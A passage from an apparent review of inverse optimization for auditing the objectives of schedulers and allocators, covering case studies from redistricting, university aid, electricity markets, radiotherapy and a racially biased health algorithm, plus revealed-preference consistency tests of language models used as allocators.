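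The error about idle time probably came from a few short production gaps in the past plans. The researchers couldn't explain these gaps. A very high penalty on idle time would have made those plans look far from optimal, so the method estimated a moderate one. The ten unusual days in the 90/10 log distorted the estimate of A's share in a similar way.

The nine confirmations are weaker evidence than they may seem. Most manufacturers would probably agree that shortages are bad and that the plant should keep running. The planner also confirmed only the direction of each priority, not the size of its weight. For example, the planner agreed that some products get more attention than others, but the researchers didn't learn whether these were the products with the largest weights. They note that a high penalty for low stock could also come from forecasts that regularly underestimate demand for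 a product. Similarly, a scheduler that reserves extra capacity for group A may simply have a poor forecast of A's jobs.

Neither check can rule out a term that nobody listed. The researchers left out some business-specific objectives for confidentiality, and the model still predicted reasonably well. Asking a planner for the candidate terms is sensible when building a planning tool, but the operator of an audited system may have a reason to omit some.

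### Iowa's congressional districts

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and those who do it rarely admit it. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization*, by Smith and Boutilier, looks for signs of gerrymandering in Iowa's 2022 congressional map. The state legislature rejected the first map drawn by an independent commission and accepted the second.

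The forward problem assigns Iowa's 99 counties to four districts without splitting any county. Its objective is a weighted sum of population imbalance, the length of the district boundaries (a measure of compactness) and the efficiency gap. The efficiency gap compares how many votes each party wastes, either on losing candidates or on winners who didn't need them.

| | Rejected map | Accepted map |
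|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from equal population | 63 people | 53 people |
| Efficiency gap, in favour of Republicans | 0.088 | 0.416 |
| Weight on equal population | 0.933 | 1 |
| Weight on compactness | 0.055 | 0 |
| Weight on a small efficiency gap | 0.011 | 0 |

In a second analysis, Smith and Boutilier replaced the term for a small efficiency gap with one that rewards a Republican advantage. The new term got zero weight for both maps. They conclude that the results support the hypothesis that nobody intentionally gerrymandered the accepted map. But they question whether a 16% improvement in population balance, which amounts to ten people in districts of almost 800,000, justifies a 372% increase in the efficiency gap.

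The conclusion changes if equal population is treated as a limit rather than a goal. Smith and Boutilier report that the ALARM Project, which simulates possible maps, allowed populations to deviate by up to 0.5%, or about 4,000 people per district. Compared with those simulated maps, the accepted map's efficiency gap was unusual enough to suggest gerrymandering. Few other maps do as well as the accepted one if the goal is to equalize population down to the last person, but a limit leaves many alternatives, so the state's choice of this map needs explaining. The maps alone can't show which treatment is right, just as the plan (0, 4) couldn't show whether the scheduler gave A's jobs a high penalty or had a contract to run them.

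It is also unclear whose objective the weights describe, because the commission drew both maps and the legislature chose between them. The accepted map has more equal district populations and a larger Republican advantage, so either aim could explain the legislature's choice.

The calculation was also approximate. To make it manageable, Smith and Boutilier merged neighbouring counties in 64 different ways and compared the real maps only with those that the merged counties allowed. The rejected map scored better than any of these alternatives, so the comparison left out at least some good maps. In their tests, using 64 merged versions instead of one halved the median error in the weights to 0.23, which is still about 20 times the rejected map's weight of 0.011 on a small efficiency gap.

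### University financial aid

*Revealing Objectives in University Financial Aid* (Bara, 2025) applies inverse optimization to 3,130 US institutions, using federal data for the 2021–22 academic year. The model assumes four goals: giving aid to many students, directing it to those in need, gaining prestige and controlling costs. Private nonprofit universities put 54.8% of the weight on prestige and awarded an average of $23,155 per student. Public universities put 59.7% on reaching many students and gave smaller awards. For-profit institutions mostly balanced reaching many students with meeting need. Bara concludes that universities often use aid to improve their reputation instead of widening access.

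An auditor would want this kind of finding, but it depends on the four goals being the right ones. Suppose a college offers large discounts because it would otherwise have empty places. Filling places isn't one of the four goals, so the model would attribute the discounts to something else, perhaps prestige. The exact percentages also rely on the model's assumptions, because one year of aid decisions from each institution gives little variation from which to infer its trade-offs.

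Evidence from outside the model could help distinguish these explanations. For instance, if a published ranking changed its formula, universities that care mainly about prestige should change their awards more than those that mainly want to fill places. Minutes of the meetings where universities set their aid budgets might be more direct evidence.

### An electricity market with a public objective

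The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs an electricity market in the United States. It publishes the bids of producers and consumers, which make up the objective, but the constraints are secret because US law protects information about the transmission network. *Inverse Optimization for the Recovery of Market Structure from Market Outcomes* (Birge, Hortacsu and Pavlin, 2017) recovers the missing constraints from market prices.

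MISO explicitly solves an optimization problem, whereas most inverse optimization only assumes that the decision-maker acts as if it does. According to Birge (2021), *Network Structure and its Impact on Commodity Markets*, MISO typically solves this problem every five minutes for the spot market and every hour for the day-ahead market. It also publishes the resulting dual variables as a price for electricity at each location and a congestion price for each active transmission constraint.

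If we ignore losses during transmission, the prices at location i and a reference location r satisfy

Σₖ Dₖᵢ ρₖ = πᵣ − πᵢ.

Here πᵢ and πᵣ are the electricity prices at location i and at the reference location, ρₖ is the congestion price of constraint k, and Dₖᵢ is the unknown effect that supplying one more unit at i has on that constraint. Suppose only one line is congested, with a congestion price of $20, and electricity is $10 cheaper at i than at the reference location. Then Dₖᵢ is 0.5, so each extra unit supplied at i adds half a unit to the flow on that line.

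When several lines are congested at once, one set of prices isn't enough. The analyst needs prices from enough periods with different patterns of congestion to get as many independent equations as unknowns. A line that is never congested always has a congestion price of zero, so the prices contain no information about it.

Across a range of cases from 2010 and 2011, the local prices predicted from the recovered network had a 92% correlation with the actual prices. This is good evidence that the network is useful for predicting prices. A more direct test of the network would compare it with MISO's own network data, which isn't public.

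Published prices would also help an auditor of the cluster. If the operator had published the solver's prices for Day 1 (0.3 for capacity and 0.4 for A's floor), the auditor could have calculated the exact penalties instead of a range. A's penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and B's would be 0.3.

In other electricity markets, the bids are unknown. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (2023) is about inferring them from market results.

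### Radiotherapy plans with more than one explanation

A radiotherapy planner has to give the tumour enough radiation while protecting the organs around it. In the forward problem, the planner chooses the intensity of many small beams, with limits on the dose to the tumour and nearby tissue. In *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer start with 32 possible objectives for treating prostate cancer, such as minimising the highest dose to the bladder, and look for a small set that explains a given treatment plan.

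Four methods often chose different sets for the same patient. The results of two of them for one patient show how little the fit can reveal about a particular objective:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | Highest dose, average dose | Highest dose |
| Rectum | Highest dose | Highest dose |
| Tops of the thigh bones | None | Highest dose on the left, highest dose on the right |
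| Tumour and surrounding margin | Three objectives | Two objectives |
| Plan's score above the best possible | 8.8% | 9.0% |

With all 32 objectives available, the plan's score was still 8.6% above the best possible. Both short lists therefore explain the plan almost as well as the full list. The first suggests that the planner gave no weight to the thigh bones beyond meeting the constraints, while the second includes an objective for each of them. An auditor would have almost no reason to prefer one list to the other based on fit.

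Some results didn't depend on the method. For every patient, all four methods included the highest dose to the bladder or to the rectum. An auditor could report this with more confidence than any one method's list, although all the methods started from the same 32 candidates.

Ajayi and colleagues used 24 synthetic data sets, whose treatment plans came from an optimization model designed to imitate clinical practice, not from direct records of clinicians' choices. A good fit to these plans is therefore only indirect evidence of what clinicians value.

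Other radiotherapy studies have a more practical aim. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) looks for weights that approximately reproduce past treatments. A planner could use such weights even if they aren't the ones the original clinicians had in mind.

*Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out that several studies of radiotherapy trade-offs use only plans that clinicians accepted. Rejected plans can contain information that accepted ones lack. If a clinician rejects a plan that scores well under the inferred weights, the model may be missing an objective or a constraint.

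### Checking inferred costs against survival

Chan, Eberg and colleagues (2019), in *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance*, studied colon cancer care in Ontario using patient outcomes, which the decision-makers didn't choose. They represent a patient's care as a route through a network of consultations, tests and treatments. They first look for penalties that bring the recommended routes as close as possible to the lowest total penalty. Then they adjust the penalties so that the routes of patients with good outcomes are close to the lowest total and those of patients with bad outcomes are far from it. Each patient's route gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement with the recommendations.

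Higher scores were significantly associated with survival. The score also performed better than several measures that count the step changes needed to turn a patient's route into a recommended one.

When the researchers inferred the costs from the recommended routes alone, the association could disappear or even reverse. Costs that explain the guidelines can therefore be a poor indicator of which departures from them matter for patients.

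Survival is a more independent check than asking the people who wrote the guidelines whether the costs look sensible. But patient outcomes also helped determine the final costs, so the association with survival shows that the score is a useful measure of care. It is much weaker evidence that the people who wrote the guidelines had those costs in mind.

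## How would an audit of an AI scheduler or allocator work?

No published study appears to have used inverse optimization to audit the objective of an AI scheduler or allocator in everyday use. Research on MISO's electricity market, where a solver makes the allocations, comes close, but the objective there was public and researchers were looking for secret constraints. An audit procedure for such systems is therefore still a proposal, though researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly on simulated data or human decisions.

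The nearest work on AI systems concerns prediction models. In *Critical Approaches to Inverse Optimization and Other Algorithmic Technologies*, Smith (2025) considers how an auditor who can query a model but can't see its training data could tell whether the developer trained it on too few examples from some group. The forward problem is training, which minimizes the model's total error over all examples. A group with few examples contributes little to that total, as if its errors had a low weight. Smith runs the model on a representative data set and infers which weights on those examples best explain its predictions. To test whether a group's weight could be due to chance, Smith shuffles the group labels many times, repeats the calculation, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the original.

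In the experiments, Smith removed minority-group examples from training sets. The correlation between the inferred and true imbalance was 0.35 across all models and 0.68 for the best type, support vector classifiers. The method also separated biased from unbiased training sets slightly better than existing tests, which compare prediction errors between groups. A correlation of 0.35 is too weak to judge one company's model. The auditor also has to know what type of model the company used.

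The shuffling test also works on schedules. On Day 1, equal penalties fit the plan (0, 4) because they make every split of the four unmet jobs equally good. If the scheduler had broken the tie by choosing the unmet jobs at random, the chance of all four coming from group B would have been 15 in 1,001, or 1.5%. The auditor can therefore doubt that the choice was random, but can't rule out equal penalties, because software that always lists A first would produce the same plan.

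### The steps, applied to two days of plans

Suppose the scheduler left (0, 4) unmet on both Day 1 and Day 2, and the operator declares that every unmet job counts equally. An audit could go like this:

1. Write down the feasible set for each day. On Day 2 it is 2u_A + u_B ≥ 4, with u_A between 0 and 5 and u_B between 0 and 6.
2. Write the declared objective as a formula. Here it is u_A + u_B, or one point per unmet job.
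3. Find the best possible score on each day and compare it with the scheduler's. On Day 1 the scheduler scored 4, which was the best possible. On Day 2 it scored 4 again, but (2, 0) would have scored 2.
4. Compute the compatible set. The two plans require c_A ≥ 2c_B, so A's share of the penalty is at least 2/3.
5. Add terms for anything else that might influence the plans, and compute the set again.
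6. Run the scheduler on new cases where the remaining explanations predict different plans.
7. Report the remaining range, how well it fits the plans, and which constraints the calculation assumed.

An auditor can easily make mistakes when turning written rules into a feasible set. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests of how well AI systems apply written rules. In one scheduling task, the rule allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the checking program allowed 24. In a tax task, a reference program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption. The two errors cancelled, so the total exemption of $4,000 was correct. An auditor should therefore test the checking software on plans just inside and just outside each limit, because a correct total doesn't prove that the software applies the rules correctly.

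Adding suspected terms can change what the auditor is able to claim. Suppose the scheduler might also count unmet hours, and might add an extra penalty for A's jobs. Day 2's objective then becomes

α(u_A + u_B) + β(2u_A + u_B) + γu_A,

where none of the weights is negative. This gives c_A = α + 2β + γ and c_B = α + β, so the condition c_A ≥ 2c_B reduces to γ ≥ α. Either the number of unmet jobs has no weight of its own, or the scheduler adds an extra penalty for A's jobs that is at least as large as its basic penalty per job. The auditor can report this without knowing β.

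The range in the final report should also allow for errors in the log. According to *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, an inverse problem can have a locally unique answer and still be poorly conditioned, meaning that a small change in the data can change the answer a lot. An auditor can check for this by repeating the calculation with slightly altered logs.

### Why a declared objective is easier to test

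The operator can verify the Day 2 result by hand. The plan (2, 0) runs three A jobs and all six B jobs in exactly 12 hours and leaves two jobs unmet instead of four. The auditor doesn't need a normalisation, a prior guess or a complete list of the scheduler's possible goals.

To find an unknown objective, the auditor would have to make all these choices, and the operator could dispute each of them. Testing a declared objective gives a narrower finding. If the objective fails the test, then either it is wrong, the assumed constraints are wrong, or the solver isn't competent, but the test doesn't show which.

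Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a declaration is true, the auditor needs evidence against it, such as the better plan on Day 2. If the law instead presumed the declaration false, the operator would have a much harder task. The operator could show that every plan was optimal under the declared penalties, but other penalties might fit the same plans.

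For a scheduler that makes mistakes, the auditor should decide before the test how large a shortfall counts as a failure. This threshold sets the rate of false accusations.

The declaration also has to be precise enough for a test to contradict it. The prompt for Jadhav and colleagues' language-model scheduler listed four goals to balance but gave no weights. A plan clearly contradicts such an instruction only if another feasible plan does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. On Day 2, neither (0, 4) nor (2, 0) is better for both groups, so the result would not contradict a promise to "balance the needs of A and B." The auditor should get a formula from the operator before running any tests. Otherwise the operator could respond to the Day 2 result by saying that "equal" had meant equal per hour.

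Cen and Alur note that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions. Even after a clear failure, the auditor would need other evidence, such as internal documents, to show that somebody chose to favour A.

### A preference, a rule or a shortcut?

The most serious complication is a rule that the auditor doesn't know about, such as the contract guaranteeing that all of A's jobs run. It could explain Day 1, and it also reconciles equal penalties with Day 2, with a price of 1 on capacity and 1 on the contract:

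(1, 1) = 1 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 0).

So (0, 4) is the best plan that the contract allows, and the declaration was true but incomplete. The contract's shadow price of 1 means that if the scheduler could drop one A job, it could run two more B jobs, and the total number of unmet jobs would fall by one.

The auditor can look for such a rule by assuming the declaration is true and asking which constraint would explain the plans. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, develop methods for problems where the objective is known and linear but the feasible set is unknown. For the cluster, the constraint is simple enough to find by hand, and the auditor can ask the operator whether such a contract exists.

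An approximate solver can also produce plans that seem to show a preference. Some schedulers follow a quick rule, such as starting the longest jobs first, instead of searching for the best plan. On Day 2, a scheduler using this rule runs all five of A's two-hour jobs and then has time for only two of B's. On Day 1, all the jobs are equally long, and the scheduler might take A's first because of their place in the list. Both days then end with (0, 4), though no part of the software gives A a higher weight.

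An auditor who can run the scheduler on invented cases can separate these explanations. Four useful cases are:

- Day 2 with three more A jobs and six more hours of capacity, so that A wants 8 jobs and the cluster has 18 hours;
- Day 2 with A's jobs taking four hours each and 22 hours of capacity;
- Day 1 with capacity for only 6 hours;
- Day 2 with the groups swapped, so that A has the six one-hour jobs and B has the five two-hour jobs.

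The table gives the unmet jobs that each explanation predicts. All five explanations fit the original two days.

| Explanation | More A jobs | Four-hour A jobs | Capacity of 6 | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unmet A job counts 3 times as much | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (2, 6) | (0, 2) |
| An unmet A job counts 10 times as much | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Equal penalties, but all A jobs must run | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | No plan is allowed | (0, 2) |
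| Equal penalties, but at least five A jobs must run | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 6) or (3, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Longest jobs first, then list order | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 6) | (4, 0) |

The case with a capacity of 6 hours distinguishes a strict rule from a very high weight. A wants 8 hours of work that day, so no plan can satisfy the contract. A solver that treats the contract as a strict rule would report an error, while one that gives it a very high weight would run six A jobs. But a developer might have added a fallback that relaxes the contract when it can't be met. The rule would then work like a very high weight, and the auditor can treat it as one.

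Swapping the groups shows whether the scheduler responds to who the customers are or to the length of their jobs. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest a similar experiment for medical advice, using two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The scheduler might recognise A's customers by the time of day they submit jobs, in which case swapping only the labels would miss the preference.

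Comparing several planners that work under the same rules might also help. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from experts with different objectives to infer the constraints they share and the preferences of each. If an operator ran several schedulers with different goals and none ever dropped an A job, a shared contract would be a likely explanation.

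The contract and the higher weight have the same effect on B's customers on both original days, so the auditor should report that the scheduler protected A's jobs to B's detriment, even if the cause is still unclear.

### Proxies and missing records

The operator might declare a fair objective but measure its inputs badly. Suppose the scheduler weights each unmet job by urgency, which the software estimates from how often that customer complained last year. If A's customers complain three times as often about equally urgent jobs, the effective penalties are (3, 1). Someone who read only the objective in the code would see a weight called "urgency" and might find nothing wrong. The plans would reveal the higher weight on A, but the auditor would have to trace the input data to explain it.

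Missing records can also hide a preference. Suppose a filter had rejected four of B's jobs on Day 1 before they reached the scheduler. The scheduler's log would show eight jobs from A, two from B and enough capacity for all ten. The logged plan would be optimal for any non-negative penalties, even though B's customers had lost four jobs. To detect this, the auditor needs a record of what customers requested, preferably from the customers themselves. Leaving out whole days can be just as misleading. If the operator supplies only Day 1, equal penalties pass.

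Operators can have a legitimate reason to withhold records. *Privacy-and-Utility-Aware Publishing of Schedules* (Basmer, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that infer sensitive information about jobs from a published schedule. An operator might remove or alter details before releasing a log to prevent this. Confidential access to the original log would be safer for an audit, because changes that protect customers could also change the inferred penalties.

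### Written code and learned policies

If a person wrote the scheduler's objective, reading the code is better than inferring the weights from plans. The auditor still has to confirm that the operator runs that version of the code.

Code from a language model needs more checking. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 6,292 optimization models that 13 language models had written from descriptions of 484 problems. Experts found errors in the objective in 92 cases, in the constraints in 571 and in the decision variables in 1,126. The solver code had errors of its own in 675 cases, some of which may overlap with these. The mistakes included reversing the sign of an objective, turning "exactly two" into "at most two", and leaving out of the code a constraint that was correct in the formulas.

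A correct answer on a test case doesn't rule out such errors. For some of the language models, up to 31.1% of the attempts that matched the correct optimal value still contained a mistake. Suppose the cluster's generated code works out that it must drop 4 hours of work, but counts each dropped job as one hour. On Day 1 every job takes one hour, so the code passes. On Day 2 it treats (0, 4) as no worse than any other way to drop four jobs, and may return it even if the penalties are equal. An auditor who assumed the code contained the correct constraint would conclude that the scheduler favours A.

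In Li and colleagues' sample, constraint errors were about six times as common as objective errors. If a language model wrote the scheduler, the auditor should therefore check the constraints carefully before blaming a hidden preference. Li and colleagues also built a system of AI agents that compares the problem description, the formulas and the code. One agent checks whether the objective has the right direction and terms, which could catch a spurious or missing goal. The system reported no errors in 85% of error-free models, compared with 48% for a single agent. But it scored only 0.54 for detecting objective errors in real outputs, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms, so a person would still need to read the objective.

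A learned policy may have no explicit objective for the auditor to read. The auditor can still test the operator's declaration, because comparing (0, 4) with (2, 0) requires only the plans and the constraints. However, a poor score might come from poor training. Swapping the groups would show whether the network neglects B's customers or short jobs in general. Penalties fitted to the network only summarise its behaviour on the tested cases, unless the network acts as if it had one stable objective.

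### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known audit of an allocation algorithm used direct evidence about the algorithm's objective. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, these programmes have limited capacity, so giving one patient a place can mean refusing another.

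The software's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its risk scores, the objective it was built to predict, and the patients' later health and costs. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

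The gap arose because the software predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". A test of how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

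Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the difference in health disappeared. This would have raised the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of the group. Like the comparison between (0, 4) and (2, 0) on Day 2, the simulation finds an available allocation that serves the declared goal better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A new version that combined predictions of cost and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

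Inverse optimization might have given a misleading explanation. Suppose an auditor had only the scores and the patients' records, and listed two possible terms in the objective, the number of chronic illnesses and the patient's race. Around the cutoff, the fitted weights would have made being White worth about one extra illness. This would have described the disparity correctly but suggested that the software gave White patients a bonus. The actual remedy was to change what the software predicted. To find the real cause, the auditor would have needed to list future costs as a third term.

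When an auditor suspects a proxy, a small sample may be enough to compare the alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on the same problem, using 1,024 patients and three possible targets: chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. The results indicate that a sample of this size can be enough to identify which target produces the least bias. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the intended goal. Under that requirement, the cluster's operator would have had to explain why complaints were a good measure of urgency.

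## Do AI allocators act as if they had one stable objective?

The penalties that an auditor fits to a log mean little if no single objective explains the plans. A poor fit doesn't prove that there is no such objective, because the auditor may have listed the wrong terms. Economists have a test that doesn't require a list. It checks whether any objective could explain a set of choices, assuming only that more of each good is better.

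### Looking for contradictions

The test comes from the study of shoppers, who choose quantities of several goods at known prices within a budget. At the cluster, the goods are A's and B's completed jobs, the price of a job is the number of hours it takes, and the budget is the capacity. (So "price" here doesn't mean a dual variable.)

Suppose the scheduler leaves (0, 4) unmet on Day 2, so it runs five A jobs and two B jobs. The auditor then swaps the two groups' jobs, giving A six one-hour jobs and B five two-hour jobs. The scheduler now runs two A jobs and five B jobs.

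| | Hours per job (A, B) | Jobs run (A, B) | Hours used | Hours needed for the other day's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | 12 | 9 |
| Groups swapped | (1, 2) | (2, 5) | 12 | 9 |

On Day 2 the scheduler could have run (2, 5) in 9 hours and still had time for B's sixth job. It ran (5, 2) instead, so any objective it maximises must rank (5, 2) above (2, 5). On the swapped day it could have run (5, 2) and had time for A's sixth job, but it ran (2, 5), which requires the opposite ranking. No objective over A's and B's completed jobs can satisfy both.

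The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this check to longer chains of choices. Let x_t be the bundle chosen at prices p_t. It is directly revealed preferred to another chosen bundle x_s if x_s was affordable at the time:

p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t.

A chain of such comparisons also counts as a revealed preference. GARP requires that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then x_t cost at least as much as x_s when the shopper chose x_s.

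Afriat's theorem, from 1967, makes this more than a list of forbidden patterns. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains, choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good explains all of them. (A utility function is an objective to maximise.) This is also equivalent to the existence of numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of choices.

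Here u_t is the utility of choice t and λ_t is the value of one more unit of budget. For the two days above, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats the test as a form of inverse optimization. In his main example, an observer probes a radar to learn whether it adapts by maximising a utility function. For N choices, the test's inequalities form a linear program with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints. A solution also gives a utility function that fits the choices, but any increasing transformation of that function fits equally well. When a planner passes the test, the auditor is therefore left with a compatible set of objectives, usually a much larger set than if the objective had to be linear.

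Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how close a set of choices comes to passing the test. The auditor multiplies every budget by a factor e, at most 1, before comparing bundles, and the index is the largest e for which the choices pass. In the example it is 9/12, or 0.75. Loosely, one objective could explain both plans if the auditor allowed the scheduler to waste a quarter of its capacity.

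The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the scheduler had run (4, 4) on the swapped day. That plan would have taken exactly 12 hours on Day 2, so shrinking Day 2's budget by any amount would remove the comparison and the contradiction with it. Andrews proves that this happens with probability zero if prices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and every choice uses its whole budget. An auditor who can choose the job lengths should therefore prefer irregular ones, such as 1.83 hours.

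### When almost anything passes

The 90/10 log passes the test perfectly because an objective that scores its two plans equally is consistent with every day's choice. Varying only the capacity from day to day wouldn't make the test stricter. With fixed job lengths, a plan that fills a larger capacity never fits on a day with a smaller one, so no contradiction can arise.

Even the two days with different job lengths are a weak test. Each day has three plans that use the full capacity, and only three of the nine possible pairs violate GARP. A scheduler that picked one of these plans at random each day would pass two-thirds of the time.

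The problem gets worse as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the fraction of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their two-budget example, this fraction rises from 82% (40/49) with two goods to about 95% with three. They prove that for a fixed number of observations, the fraction approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying.

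A violation needs a cycle of choices, each affordable when the shopper made the one before. At some point in the cycle, the shopper must move to a budget where prices are lower on average relative to income. The new bundle would have been affordable under the earlier budget only if the shopper spent heavily on goods that were relatively cheap then. This often happens by chance with two goods, but less often with many, because a random shopper spreads the money widely and the price differences average out.

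In simulations based on prices from grocery purchases, more than 90% of random choices passed with 10 observations and 9 goods. With 50 observations, it took 20 goods for the pass rate to reach 95%. An auditor who treated each of 20 customers as a separate good would therefore learn almost nothing from 50 schedules that passed.

Additional assumptions can make the test stricter. With 24 goods and 10 observations, 99.96% of random choices pass. Only 0.5% pass if the test also assumes that the objective is a sum of separate functions for six groups of four goods. But then a failure could mean that the grouping is wrong. The auditor should report how often random plans would have passed the version of the test they used.

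In the best-known result on language models, Andrews reports that Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. The average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods, where the test is strongest, but fairly few budgets, which weakens it. Andrews also cites a study in which giving the model a professional role, such as "economist", substantially reduced GARP compliance.

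### Consistent rankings, unstable strengths

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. The Boltzmann model holds by construction for a single-token choice, though not for a whole plan. The temperature setting is 1/β, and the language model's internal scores for the tokens are the values. With open-weight models, the researchers could read these scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

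The models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk. Their rankings were also almost free of cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1. But adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no effect. When the two portfolios were identical, most models still favoured one because of its position in the list.

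An auditor could often trust the order of such a model's preferences, but not a ratio of penalties inferred from how often it chose each plan. Estimated risk aversion also differed by a factor of nearly four between models, so switching models could change an allocation even with the same instructions.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked models for amounts of money in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a person's preferences. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Others gave two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers.

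If a model has one stable objective, its answers should agree with each other. Suppose it values flight X at $400 and flight Y at $460, and the flights are offered at $300 and $330. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $130 more, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model answers $70 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

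Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers divided the questions into nine groups and gave every item its own value, with no assumption about which features mattered. For five models, no set of values fitted the average answers in any of the nine groups, after allowing for chance. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values fitted in four of the groups. The best possible values still missed by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

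The two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons per model, so here too the direction of the preferences was much more reliable than their size. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever the person buys. Ford and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, so people might be just as inconsistent. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, which is weak evidence about any objective of their own. The inconsistency matters more for a hybrid scheduler, because the coefficients the language model gives the solver could depend on how the software asks for them.

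### Language models as allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each distribute tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of differing ability. Each of the 63 cases had 50 tasks, either mathematics problems or questions that required combining several facts. Efficiency was the number of tasks solved relative to their cost. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient, so it was 1 if all recipients got the same number of tasks and close to 0 if one recipient got nearly all of them. The overall score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

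| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, first of the 20 models | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, fourth | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High, last | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among those with the best results so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

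Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. Inverse optimization gives reason for more caution. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both fairness and efficiency, so no positive weights on the two measures would make its allocations better. For any non-negative weights on the two averages, one of the two simple rules beats all 20 models. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the models.

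Much of this could be error rather than preference. The models saw only the three most recent turns, while the rules used running totals. Some of the strongest chat models also relied heavily on the initial ability ratings and gave tasks to recipients whose results didn't justify it. If an auditor fitted weights to these allocations, the weights would reflect the limited history and the reliance on initial ratings, along with any preference for efficiency.

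Changing the instructions gives better evidence about trade-offs. When the researchers limited the reasoning before each choice to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-High moved in the same direction. If the limit had only caused more mistakes, efficiency would probably have fallen too. The models behaved as if the weight on equality had dropped, although the limit included no instruction about goals.

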